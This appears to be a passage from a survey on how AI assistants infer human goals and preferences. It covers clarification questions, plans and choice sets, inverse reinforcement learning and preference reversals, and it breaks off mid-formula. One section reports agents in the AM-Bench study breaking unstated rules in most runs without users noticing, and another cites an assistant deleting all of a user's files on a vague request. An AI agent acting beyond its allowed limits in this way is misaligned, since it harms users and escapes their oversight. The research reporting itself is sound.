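### How CLIPS compared with literal assistants and GPT-4V

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran CLIPS on 30 of these puzzles and showed them to 100 people, who each judged 15. They compared it with versions that used only the person's words or only her actions, with assistants that took instructions literally, and with GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could interpret images. The table gives the average probability each assigned to the true goal, how many of the actions it chose were among the best, and how many of the best actions it chose.

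| | Probability of true goal | Chosen actions that were best | Best actions that it chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 74% | 97% | 97% |
| People | 67% | 83% | 85% |
| Words only | 55% | 90% | 83% |
| Actions only | 31% | 43% | 40% |
| Literal assistant (better version) | – | 65% | 54% |
| GPT-4V | 29% | 39% | 37% |

GPT-4V's 29% was barely better than guessing among four gems. Plans with the literal assistant took about 1.5 times as many steps as plans with CLIPS. CLIPS also did well on 25 problems in a simulated household. In one, a person puts three plates on the table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?", and the assistant has to infer that she wants three of each.

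The test conditions favoured CLIPS in some ways. The simulated person it helped followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes, and GPT-4V saw only the last frame of each animation that people watched. CLIPS also checks every possible goal in turn, which works for four gems but not for every request an office assistant might get. The comparison shows what a general-purpose model lacked in 2024, and newer models may do much better.

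### What language models understand from hints

Most assistants in use today are language models, which interpret requests without an explicit list of goals or plans. In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) tested how well such models recognise what people imply. They wrote 30 remarks that someone might type to a chatbot. Ten hinted at a question, ten at a wish for advice (such as "I don't know how to start this assignment"), and ten expressed a feeling. In the first experiment, 51 people and five models sorted the remarks into these types. GPT-4o agreed with the most common human answer on 26 of the 30, GPT-4 on 22, and GPT-3.5 on 10, which is no better than guessing. People often disagreed with each other too, and two picked at random would give the same answer only 61% of the time.

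In the second experiment, 84 people rated chatbots' replies to the same remarks on a five-point scale. Replies scored up to 0.4 points higher, depending on the type of remark, when the researchers had given the model that type. In the third, 29 people compared ten pairs of replies and chose the one from the model given the type of remark 68% of the time. That figure probably overstates the difference, because Hota and Jokinen drew the ten pairs from those with the largest gaps in ratings. In both experiments the researchers gave the model the kind of hint to respond to, so the results show that people like replies that address a hint, but they don't show that models can identify one.

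Models may have learned more about implicature than they normally use. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, gave models a short summary of Grice's theory before asking them 520 questions about implied meanings such as irony, indirect requests and white lies. Every model scored 3 to 10 percentage points higher than it did with the better of two ordinary prompts, and GPT-4o scored above the human average. Naming the theory without explaining it raised the larger models' scores by 1 to 3 points, presumably because their training data described it.

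The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so understanding a hint is probably not the main difficulty for the best models now. A test question about what a speaker means also shows that there is something to work out, whereas in real tasks an assistant first has to notice that something is missing.

### What agents do when instructions are incomplete

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this using agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a folder or producing a sales report. One version gave full instructions. The others left out the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the rules about what the agent could do, or made one of these vague. Five models, each running in four harnesses (software that passes a model information and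 runs the tools it calls), attempted every version three times.

Huang and colleagues checked separately whether the agent finished the intended task and whether it followed the intended rules, including rules it hadn't been told. The last column of the table is their estimate of how often agents would have done both if someone had fully answered every request for clarification.

| Left out | Finished | Kept to the rules | Did both | Did both, if questions were answered |
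|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% | 99% | 77% | – |
| Goal | 14% | 93% | 13% | 37% |
| Context | 21% | 92% | 19% | 29% |
| Rules | 78% | 5% | 0% | 3% |

When the instructions left out the goal, agents usually didn't finish. Some sensibly stopped to ask, but nobody replied during the experiment. When the instructions left out the rules, agents finished as often as with full instructions but broke at least one rule in 95% of runs. A user who looked only at the finished work might not notice the violations.

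The 0% is partly due to the test's design. The researchers deliberately gave agents tools that would break the rules, and nobody can reliably follow a rule they haven't been told. A careful assistant might still have guessed some of them, such as not opening other people's login details. Agents given vague rules did much better than those given none, succeeding in 34% of runs. Agents rarely asked about rules, presumably because nothing in the task suggested that one was missing, so the estimate in the last column is low.

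The two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, did best with full instructions but came fourth and fifth out of five on average when the instructions were incomplete or vague. The harness also had a large effect on how often agents asked for clarification. They asked in 27% of the incomplete tasks in one harness and in about 10% in the other three.

Models vary widely in how readily they ask questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each attempted 100 incomplete office tasks and could question the user at any time. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked, on average, about halfway through the work, when the answer might have required them to redo some of it.

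*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) offers one explanation, which is that developers train models mainly to answer questions, not to judge when they need to ask one. Telling a model to ask may not help. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), Li, Wu and Meng found that models given this instruction either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to be useful. They propose training models on when to ask and what to ask, with one reward for asking only when a request is ambiguous and another for questions whose answers make the correct response more likely.

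### What developers tell their models

Developers also publish rules on how their models should read requests. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, which Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, says requests should be "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from, so offering only one could be too literal. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed, so rewriting it would be too liberal. The document says Claude should ask in cases of "genuine ambiguity", but it lists asking more than necessary on simple tasks as a fault.

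OpenAI (2025) gives a more serious example in its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its own models. A user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. The Model Spec says that to avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate".

Both rules seem sensible, but they don't specify how ambiguous a request must be before the system should ask a question. That depends on how likely a mistake is and how serious it would be.

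### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a woman tells her assistant to email a report to Sam, and she knows two people of that name. The assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that she means Sam in accounts and a 30% chance that she means Sam at another company. Sending it to the right one is worth 10 to her, and sending it to the wrong one is worth −20. If the assistant acts on the likelier reading, the expected value is

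0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1.

If the assistant asks first and the user answers correctly, it will send the report to the right person, which is worth 10 points minus a penalty for bothering her. Asking is therefore better if the penalty is less than 9 points, which is the 30% chance of a mistake multiplied by the 30-point difference between the right outcome and the wrong one. Decision theorists call this expected improvement from having the answer the value of information.

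The same calculation shows why a fixed confidence threshold works badly, since the same level of confidence can justify acting in one case and asking in another. If the assistant were 95% sure which Sam she meant, acting would be worth 8.5 and asking would add only 1.5. But if the report were so sensitive that sending it to the wrong Sam was worth −1,000, acting at 95% confidence would be worth −40.5. Sending nothing would be better, at 0, and asking would add 10 to that.

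People also misread questions. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she gives the wrong answer, whichever Sam she means. The assistant still does best by following her answer, but the expected value is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, so asking adds 6 instead of 9.

Sometimes it is better to act first and let the user correct any mistake. Suppose a user wants the report saved in Sam's folder, and the system has a 0.7 chance of choosing the right folder. Having the report there is worth 10 to her. If it is in the wrong folder, she will notice and have it moved, which lowers the value to 8. Acting immediately is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4 on average, so asking is better only if it lowers the value by less than 0.6. This reasoning fails if she might not notice the mistake, or if it can't be undone, as with a sent email or a deleted file.

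### Choosing the question

CLIPS could not ask questions, but its first author, Tan Zhi-Xuan, later worked on REVOIR, a program that can. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A language model lists several things the user might mean and rates how well each fits the conversation. It then suggests some questions, predicts how the user would answer each one under each reading, and estimates how much better it could do with the answer. REVOIR asks the best question only if that gain outweighs the trouble to the user.

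Many earlier programs instead chose the question that would reduce their uncertainty most, which can lead them to ask about trivial details. Suppose the assistant with the report is 70–30 on which Sam its user means and 50–50 on whether she wants the date in the file name. A program of this kind would ask about the date, because it is less certain about that. But if a wrong file name means a loss of only 0.2 for her, asking about the date prevents an expected loss of 0.1, compared with 9 for asking about Sam.

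Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two approaches on ambiguous factual questions. With GPT-5.4 mini as the underlying model, methods based on uncertainty gave answers of similar quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In another test, an assistant planned meals for people with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. After seeing examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the unstated preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

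REVOIR was also the only method in one comparison that needed less clarification overall when users could correct its answers. Ordinary reasoning models didn't weigh questions in this way. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned more, it generally asked fewer questions, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer instead of checking whether it had understood the user's question. Language models simulated the users in all these tests, and real people may be less patient or less clear.

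Dong, Hu and colleagues report similar results in *Value of Information* (2026) for flight booking, online shopping, medical diagnosis and a guessing game. Their method matched or beat the best confidence threshold they could find by hand for each task, and its advantage was greatest when asking a question carried a high penalty.

The user also has to be able to answer the question. *Asking What Matters* (2026) looks at people who report software faults. They may know what went wrong on their screen but not which part of the code to change. Asking them about the code wastes their time, and a bad guess could mislead the assistant.

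Sometimes the best question is a choice between two examples. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider someone showing a robot how to carry a mug of coffee. She keeps the mug away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to people. A robot that treated all her movements as equally good evidence might conclude that she doesn't mind the mug passing close to people, and would then have to unlearn this. Their robot looks for signs in her demonstrations of what she was paying attention to. It keeps what it learned about the laptop and discards what it learned about people. It then shows her two routes that differ in their distance from a person, tells her what to focus on, and asks which she prefers.

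In simulations where the robot could ask only a few questions, discarding the unreliable lessons improved its estimates of what people wanted by up to 31% over the standard method. In a study with real users, the advice on what to focus on and the discarding of unreliable lessons each helped, and they worked better together. But the robot can ask only about features on a list it has from the start, so if the list leaves out how hot the coffee is, the robot will never ask about it.

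## Actions that are small parts of long plans

People also choose without considering most of their options. A woman walking to work could turn round, catch a train to the coast or stop for a pastry, but she probably thinks of none of these. She is walking because she decided earlier to go to work, and she has that job because of decisions she made years ago. Rohin Shah says that while writing his summary of Russell's book, he wasn't considering whether to become a fireman, and he hadn't calculated that writing it was the best use of his time. The summary was part of a newsletter, which was part of other plans. IRL usually treats each action as a new comparison of everything the person could do, so an observer who relies on it will wrongly infer that people rejected options they never considered.

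### How plans screen out options

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), the philosopher Michael Bratman gives two reasons why people decide in advance what to do. They may not have time to think when they need to act. They also need to coordinate with other people and among their own activities.

In Bratman's example, he is away from home and plans to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan leaves open how he will get to the airport. He could take the afternoon limousine, a cab or a bus, but he has also arranged to meet an old friend that afternoon, which rules out the limousine. He therefore compares only the cab and the bus, on speed, convenience and cost. Bratman says that existing plans act as a "filter of admissibility" on new options. If he takes the cab, an observer can learn something about how he compares cabs with buses, but not what he thinks of limousines,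 which he may like best.

Plans can do this only if people mostly stick to them. Bratman argues that it can be reasonable to carry out a plan even when you would have dropped it if you had stopped to reconsider. Suppose a man on his way to the theatre learns that he could go to a string quartet concert instead. He would value the concert 2 units more than the play, but reconsidering would mean working out new arrangements for dinner and the journey home, which would be 3 units of trouble. He does better to carry on to the play, and an observer who assumes that he compared the two will wrongly conclude that he prefers the play.

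He probably has not done this calculation, since that would also take thought. Bratman thinks habit mostly determines when people reconsider. He considers such a habit reasonable if it serves them well enough in the long run, even if it sometimes makes them miss something better.

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned this account into a design for artificial agents. One component filters out options that conflict with the agent's plans, and another can override the filter. The paper's example is Rosie, a robot that brings a replacement tube to repair a computer screen. If Rosie finds that someone has turned the contrast down, it should reconsider, because turning it up is much cheaper than fitting a new tube. But if Rosie finds a spare tube slightly better than the one it brought, comparing them may take more time than the improvement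 is worth. A well-designed Rosie may therefore fit the worse tube even when the better one is in plain view. An observer who assumed that Rosie had compared the tubes would wrongly infer that it prefers the worse one.

Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, suggests that the override should make an agent reconsider when a conflicting option is valuable enough in a respect that takes almost no effort to check, such as a price on a sign. If people work in a similar way, an observer should pay more attention to what they do on days when something obvious might have made them reconsider. Cariani also discusses the objection that intentions are just combinations of beliefs and desires. He replies that this hardly matters to someone building an agent, because intentions can still have their own role in how the agent chooses. It hardly matters to an observer either, because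 the observer needs to know which options a plan ruled out.

People can also stick to a plan for too long, so an observer who sees someone carry on with a project can't be sure that person would choose it again today. *Building momentum* (2025) models people who persist with a long-term goal more than is optimal. In its simulations, they lose little by persisting this way when the goal's prospects change gradually.

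### Two hundred walks past a bakery

Suppose Nora walks past a bakery on 200 mornings and never goes in. An observer has two hypotheses that seem equally likely at first. Hypothesis A is that she would buy something 40% of the times she considered it, and hypothesis B is that she would do so 60% of the time.

If she considers stopping every morning, the chance that she walks past is 60% under A and 40% under B. Each morning favours A by 1.5 to 1, and 200 mornings favour it by

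1.5²⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁵ to 1.

Now suppose that she is usually thinking about getting to work and considers stopping only one time in 50. The chance that she buys something on a given morning is then 0.4/50 = 0.8% under A and 0.6/50 = 1.2% under B. The 200 mornings favour A by only

(0.992 / 0.988)²⁰⁰ ≈ 2.2 to 1.

The observer should be only about 69% sure of A, whereas the first calculation gave near certainty. The evidence is even weaker if Nora considered the bakery just once, on the first morning, and decided never to stop there on the way to work. All 200 walks then follow from that one decision, which favours A by 1.5 to 1.

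An observer can also learn something from the same 200 mornings about how often she considers stopping. If she considered it every morning, the chance that she would never go in would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁴, even under A. If she considered it one morning in 50, the chance would be about 20%. An observer who allows for both possibilities will therefore be practically certain that she rarely considers it.

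That conclusion holds only if A and B are the only hypotheses. Nora might instead dislike the bakery, and then she would walk past every morning however often she considered stopping. Her behaviour depends on how often she considers stopping multiplied by how likely she is to buy when she does. An observer who sees only that she rarely or never buys can't tell whether she rarely considers stopping or usually decides against it.

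It helps to find occasions when she must be considering it, such as when a colleague asks if she wants to stop there. If she says yes six times out of ten, her answers favour B by 2.25 to 1, which cancels out the evidence from all 200 mornings. This assumes she isn't just being polite.

### Getting the list of options wrong

A person's choice set is the set of options she actually considers. The Boltzmann rule compares the option she chose with all the others in this set, so an observer has to assume what the others were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines what happens when a robot assumes the wrong choice set. In its example, a shop sells a cheap, plain pack of peanuts and a more expensive one with flashy packaging and fewer peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that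 she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to the cheap pack being worth 2 more or 2 less to her than the flashy one. If she had seen both packs, her choice of the flashy one would justify 88% confidence that she prefers it, under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. Because she saw only one, the robot should stay at 50%.

Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who showed a robot a route across a grid with patches of lava. She picked the best route from her own choice set, and the robot inferred her preferences using a different set. They considered only cases in which the robot's set included the route she chose, since otherwise her choice would show that the set was wrong. The table shows how much worse the robot did, on average, than with the correct set. A negative number means the wrong set helped.

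| Did she consider the best route? | How the robot's set differed from hers | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Left out some of her routes | 0.04 |
| Yes | Added routes | −0.04 |
| Yes | Left out some and added others | −0.001 |
| No | Added routes | 0.23 |
| No | Left out some and added others | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in all five rows, so the typical error was harmless. The robot's beliefs often changed too little to alter what it did. The first two rows mirror each other, because any loss from using a small set when the person has a large one is matched by an equal gain when the two sets are swapped. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average loss is therefore zero if the person would choose the same thing from either set and each set is equally likely to be hers. This is an average over many people, so a particular person whose robot has the wrong set can still lose.

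The last row contains the catastrophes, including one loss of 24.7, while the worst loss in the row above was 1.6. Catastrophes can happen when the person considers only bad routes and the robot thinks she had better ones to choose from. In one case, she considered two poor routes and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot thought she had picked it from a set in which every other route was shorter and had less lava, so it inferred that she wanted long routes and plenty of lava, the opposite of what she wanted.

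A realistic bias can also do harm. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the end. The robot's set also included one route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and this difference led to a loss of 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming a large choice set. If a person considered at least two options and the robot's set includes all of them, her choice must beat at least one other option in that set, so it can't look like the worst. This doesn't hold when she considers only one option, like the shopper with the peanuts or Nora on most mornings. If Nora would rather stop at the bakery, a robot that assumes she always considers stopping there will see her choose the worse of two options 200 times. The researchers drew most of their choice sets at random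 and accept that real ones are different. For everyday behaviour, it seems safer to estimate how likely a person is to have considered each option, or to ask her.

### People who plan with ready-made routines

Another remedy is to model how people put plans together. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people choose among familiar routines as well as single actions. Someone crossing a city might choose between walking and taking a taxi because both have worked before, and never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle, even if it would be faster. If she takes the taxi, an observer who assumes she considered the bicycle could wrongly conclude that she enjoys taxi rides.

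In their model, she chooses among actions and routines by the Boltzmann rule, and then follows a routine more reliably than she chose it. The observer sees only the actions, and so has to consider every way in which routines could have produced them:

The probability of a person's actions given a reward is P(actions | reward) = Σ P(actions | routines) × P(routines | reward), where the sum is over every sequence of routines and single actions she might have followed.

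Cundy and Filan first tested this on a simulated taxi driver in a five-by-five grid. The driver lost 1 point for entering most squares but could enter up to five without losing any, perhaps because they had little traffic or he enjoyed them. He also followed imperfect routines, as a real driver might if he reached one landmark by first going to his workplace next door. Standard IRL treated such detours as evidence about which squares he liked, and with more trips it gave the true reward function a lower probability. In a harder test, their method wasn't given the driver's routines and had to consider many possible sets of them. After five trips, it gave the true reward function a probability of 55%, compared with less than 3% for standard IRL.

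The gain was much smaller with real people. In the online game Wikispeedia, players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking on links. Cundy and Filan assumed that players know how to reach some common pages, such as those on the United States or Europe, and go through them on the way to their target. The model fitted best with about 150 such pages. It correctly distinguished a player's target from another article equally far away 66% of the time, compared with 62% without routines. A hand-designed method based on the articles' text still did better. Cundy and Filan also left out games in which players used the back button, which presumably removed many of the plans that went wrong.

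The method is hard to extend to longer sequences of actions. There are 524,288 ways to divide 20 actions into consecutive chunks, and each extra action doubles the number. The observer may also have to work out what the routines are. *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (Chen, Lan and Aggarwal, 2022) presents a way to learn routines from demonstrations that nobody has divided into steps. The aim there is to reproduce complex behaviour, but a routine that reproduces what someone does may not be one she has in mind.

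### Plans that fail

A person may also run out of time or patience before she finds a complete plan. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model someone who plans a little, acts, and then plans again. The person searches through possible moves until a randomly chosen budget of effort runs out. The chance that she explores a given position next is proportional to

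exp(−f / T),

where f is the effort of getting there plus a rough estimate of how far the goal would still be, and T measures how haphazard her search is. This is the Boltzmann rule again, but it now describes what she thinks about. Once she has a partial plan, she follows it until it ends or something unexpected happens.

The observer's program, called sequential inverse plan search, keeps a collection of guesses, each a goal and a partial plan. As the person moves, the program gives less weight to guesses whose plans don't match her moves, and it extends a plan only when she reaches the end of it. Unlike standard IRL, it therefore doesn't need to work out a complete plan for every goal in advance.

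The program can also infer a person's goal from a failed attempt to reach it. One puzzle, like those Zhi-Xuan later used to test CLIPS, has three gems and keys that each work only once. A person picks up a key, walks past the door to the red gem and opens the first door on the way to the blue one. She needed to collect two more keys first, and now she is stuck. Someone watching would probably say that she wanted the blue gem and didn't think far enough ahead, and the program infers the same. A Boltzmann observer assumes that she took all the consequences into account, so it treats opening that door as evidence that she didn't want the blue gem.

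Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the program on many such puzzles. Three quarters of the way through a route, it ranked the true gem first 74% of the time. Standard IRL did so 33% of the time, no better than guessing, because the puzzle was too large for it to finish its calculations. A version given the whole route in advance scored 80%, but no assistant could use it while the person was still moving. Some of the routes came from the same model of planning that the program assumes, which helped it, but it also scored 79% on routes by five people. In a pilot, eight people guessed the goals on ten routes. Their guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with the program's and 0.51 with IRL's.

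The program picks a person's most likely goal from a short list and treats each goal as an end in itself, a limitation that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge. It can infer that someone wants the blue gem, but not whether she wants to keep it, sell it or give it to her sister. If the blue gem turned out to be unreachable, an assistant would need to know why she wanted it in order to suggest something else.

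### Foresight that varies with the situation

How far ahead a person plans can change from moment to moment. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that people plan less far ahead under time pressure and may abandon a line of thought when it leads to a large loss. Their method infers one reward function and several planners, each of which adds up rewards over a different number of steps. It also estimates how much weight each planner gets in each situation.

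They applied it to data from two video-game-like tasks, in which 52 people crossed a busy road on foot and 47 overtook cars on a motorway. The method's top prediction matched what the person did 65% of the time on foot and 72% of the time in the car. A standard method that assumes unlimited foresight scored 55% and 63%. Letting foresight vary between attempts but not within them gave 62% and 68%, so moment-to-moment changes in foresight seem to matter.

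Better predictions didn't lead to very different conclusions about what people wanted. The inferred rewards correlated with the standard method's rewards at 0.75 on foot and 0.86 in the car. Rewards from two runs of the same method correlated at 0.80 to 0.88, so allowing for limited foresight changed the rewards little more than running the program again. A program that copied the participants predicted them better still, at 69% and 79%, without inferring any preferences.

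The inferred rewards look sensible. They favoured walking forward over standing still in every part of the road, although participants often stood still more than they walked. This is what one would expect of people who want to cross but are waiting for a gap. However, both methods found this, and nobody knows exactly what the participants valued, so the study can't show which method's rewards are closer to the truth. The estimates of foresight also need caution, because on the motorway the measure of how much a driver's foresight changed near another car was only weakly reproducible between training runs.

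### A robot that turns on the radio

All these methods assume that each part of a plan serves the top-level goal. Armstrong questions this with the example of a robot that has to move object A into storage. Object B is in the way, so the top level of the robot's program passes the job of gripping B to a lower level. The lower level turns on the radio, then grips B and moves it aside, and the robot stores A. Every step except turning on the radio helps the robot store A.

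Armstrong describes two programs that could produce this behaviour. In the first, turning on the radio is a mistake. The lower level has only the goal of gripping B, but its list of methods wrongly includes turning on the radio, perhaps because the vibrations once shook B loose. It tries the radio, detects that B is still not in its grip, and then uses the gripper. In the second program, the lower level turns on the radio deliberately, to achieve a second goal that the programmer has labelled "enjoyment".

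An observer who saw the robot do this once couldn't tell which program it was running. Watching for longer might help, since a program that learns from its failures would eventually stop using the radio if it was only a bad way to grip things. Reading the code would also help, if its labels are accurate.

If the second program is the right one, the robot's overall goal isn't obvious even from the code. It could be to store A, to play music, or some mixture of the two. Armstrong thinks the question has no single answer as it stands. The lower level might be a human employee who likes the radio on while carrying out a manager's instructions, and most people would then say that the music matters for the employee's sake. It might also be a part of someone's brain with an urge that the rest of her would gladly be rid of. Armstrong gives the lower level's goal more weight the closer that level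 is to being an independent being that really enjoys the music.

The rest of the system may provide some evidence about the real goal of one part. If another part reviews how the robot works and keeps recommending that the "enjoyment" goal be deleted, that suggests the robot's real goal is storage. A company's personnel department might instead protect the employee's radio, even if it slows the work a little. If nothing in the system favours one goal over another, Armstrong thinks several accounts of its goal are equally valid.

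## Choices that contradict each other

People can resemble Armstrong's robot, which seems to have one goal or two depending on how one looks at it. Someone may choose one option over another, then reverse the order when the question takes a different form. The methods described so far assume that people have settled preferences, however badly they act on them. Many psychologists doubt this and think people often construct a preference when they need one, from whatever the situation brings to mind. If so, an observer may be trying to infer a preference that didn't exist before the question was asked.

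### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The classic evidence comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2. In the first experiment, 173 students chose a bet from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for.

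The students chose the safer bet about half the time. When they did, they later asked more for the riskier one in 83% of cases. The opposite reversal, choosing the riskier bet but asking more for the safer one, happened in only 6% of cases. Lichtenstein and Slovic think people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it down for the odds, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. A second experiment supported this: the size of the prizes affected people's prices but not their choices, and the size of the losses affected only their choices.

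To rule out carelessness, Lichtenstein and Slovic ran a third experiment in which 14 students played for real money. Each student made every decision three times, with a reminder of the earlier answers before the last one. Eleven still reversed their preference at least once. The researchers released part of an interview with one of them, who had chosen the safer bet all three times but finally priced it at 400 points and the riskier one at 550. An experimenter could sell him the riskier bet for 550 points, swap it for the safer one, which he preferred to play, and buy that back for 400. He would lose 150 points without having played either bet, and the experimenter could then repeat the trades. Of the eleven students, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about this trick. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt.

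An assistant that had seen only this student's choices would get him the safer bet, while one that had seen only the prices he gave would get him the riskier one. More observations of the same kind would make each assistant more confident.

### How much of this is noise

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether the students had settled preferences but reported them badly. They assumed that a fraction p of answers come from a true preference for the safer bet, and that students misreport their preferences at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. Under these assumptions, the results determine the value of p(1 − p), which can't be more than 0.25. The three experiments gave 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, so no value of p fits.

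This test assumes that students who prefer the safer bet make errors as often as those who prefer the riskier one. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, show how much conclusions depend on such assumptions. Suppose half of a group prefer the safer bet, and choose it 90% of the time but price it higher only 60% of the time. The other half prefer the riskier bet, and choose it 60% of the time but price it higher 90% of the time. Everyone has a settled preference and follows it more often than not in both tasks. If their errors in the two tasks are independent, 36% of all pairs of answers will show the usual reversal and 6% the opposite one. In the real-money experiment the figures were 32% and 5%.

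O'Donoghue and colleagues reanalysed 323 earlier experiments and found that, even under their strictest assumptions about noise, only 20% of the results were clearly incompatible with settled preferences. But this kind of test misses many inconsistencies. When they used newer data in which the same people had both chosen between options and priced them, and assumed that preferences and errors follow a bell curve, they rejected settled preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of results. The direction of the inconsistency was also less regular than psychologists had thought, with people more cautious when choosing in about half the groups and when pricing in the other half.

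Another experiment let people show that they had no clear preference. In *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used two bets, a 70% chance of 24 yuan and a 25% chance of 80 yuan. Participants compared each bet with alternatives such as a sure payment. They could pay 0.10 yuan to pick an option themselves or let a computer pick at random for free. A random pick loses, on average, half the difference in value between the options, so anyone who sees a difference of more than 0.20 yuan should pay. Most participants left some decisions to the computer. The researchers then simulated the experiment a million times. The simulations produced too few reversals when they assumed the same randomness in choosing and pricing, but matched the real results well when the randomness was estimated separately for each task. Preference reversals therefore seem to come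 partly from people's uncertainty about what they want and partly from the form of the question.

The effect has held up for half a century. One of the original students explained that the value of the riskier bet changed for him when he wasn't comparing it with anything. The 2024 paper *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals* shows that this can't be the whole explanation.

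### Defending a choice one didn't make

If people's choices and prices disagree, an observer might ask them to explain their choices. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found that such explanations can be unreliable. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain the choice. On three of these trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

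Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%, at the time. Counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something raises the figure to 26% at most. Participants noticed no more often when the two faces looked very different, but they did notice more often when they had unlimited time to choose. Independent judges found the explanations for swapped photographs as confident, detailed and emotional as those for unswapped ones. Some participants praised features that only the rejected face had. Others mentioned features of the face they had actually chosen, such as its smile, while holding a picture of a solemn face.

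Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swaps but were too polite to say so. Later experiments found a similar effect for tastes and smells, where people noticed no more than a third of swaps. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* cites work that still found the effect after accounting for attention, engagement with the task and social pressure.

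The first choice may still have reflected a real preference. Someone can prefer one face to another and forget which within seconds, because nothing depends on it. The experiments cast more doubt on people's explanations than on their choices. If an assistant asks "why did you pick this one?", the person may sincerely give reasons for whatever is in front of them, even if the assistant picked it by mistake.

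### The last apple

Inconsistent choices can also be sensible. In 1993 the economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who sees one apple left in the bowl and takes nothing, because it would be rude to take the last one. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. She therefore ranks taking nothing above taking an apple when one apple is left, but reverses the ranking when there are two.

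Standard theory forbids this, and so does the Boltzmann rule, under which

P(apple) / P(nothing) = exp(β[U(apple) − U(nothing)]),

whatever else is in the bowl. Suppose she leaves a last apple 90% of the time. With two equally good apples, the rule predicts that she will take neither 9 times out of 11, or 82% of the time, when in fact she nearly always takes one. An observer could try to explain the change as noise or greed and would be wrong either way.

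A person can also learn something from the menu itself. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if he offered her a choice of tea or cocaine, because the extra option would change what she thinks of him.

A guest who declines the last apple, but takes one when another would be left, has consistent preferences if the observer treats taking the last apple as a different outcome from taking one of several. But if the observer can redescribe the outcomes every time the menu changes, no behaviour will count as inconsistent, and nothing learned from one menu will carry over to the next. The observer has to know which differences matter to her. In this case, that means knowing that she thinks it's rude to take the last apple, which her choices alone don't show.

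### What people click and what they endorse

Social media companies infer preferences from behaviour on a vast scale, mostly by treating time spent and clicks as signs of what people want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the crisps or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away.

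They model each user as two decision-makers. An impulsive one moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, which happens with probability p. A reflective one decides whether to visit at all, and whether to leave whenever the impulsive one isn't in control. After each item, there is a probability q that the reflective one still has an interest in continuing. While it does, each item is worth v on average, and time spent elsewhere is worth W per item. A visit then has two phases. The first lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average and the second, in which only impulse keeps the user there, lasts p/(1 − p). So

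length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

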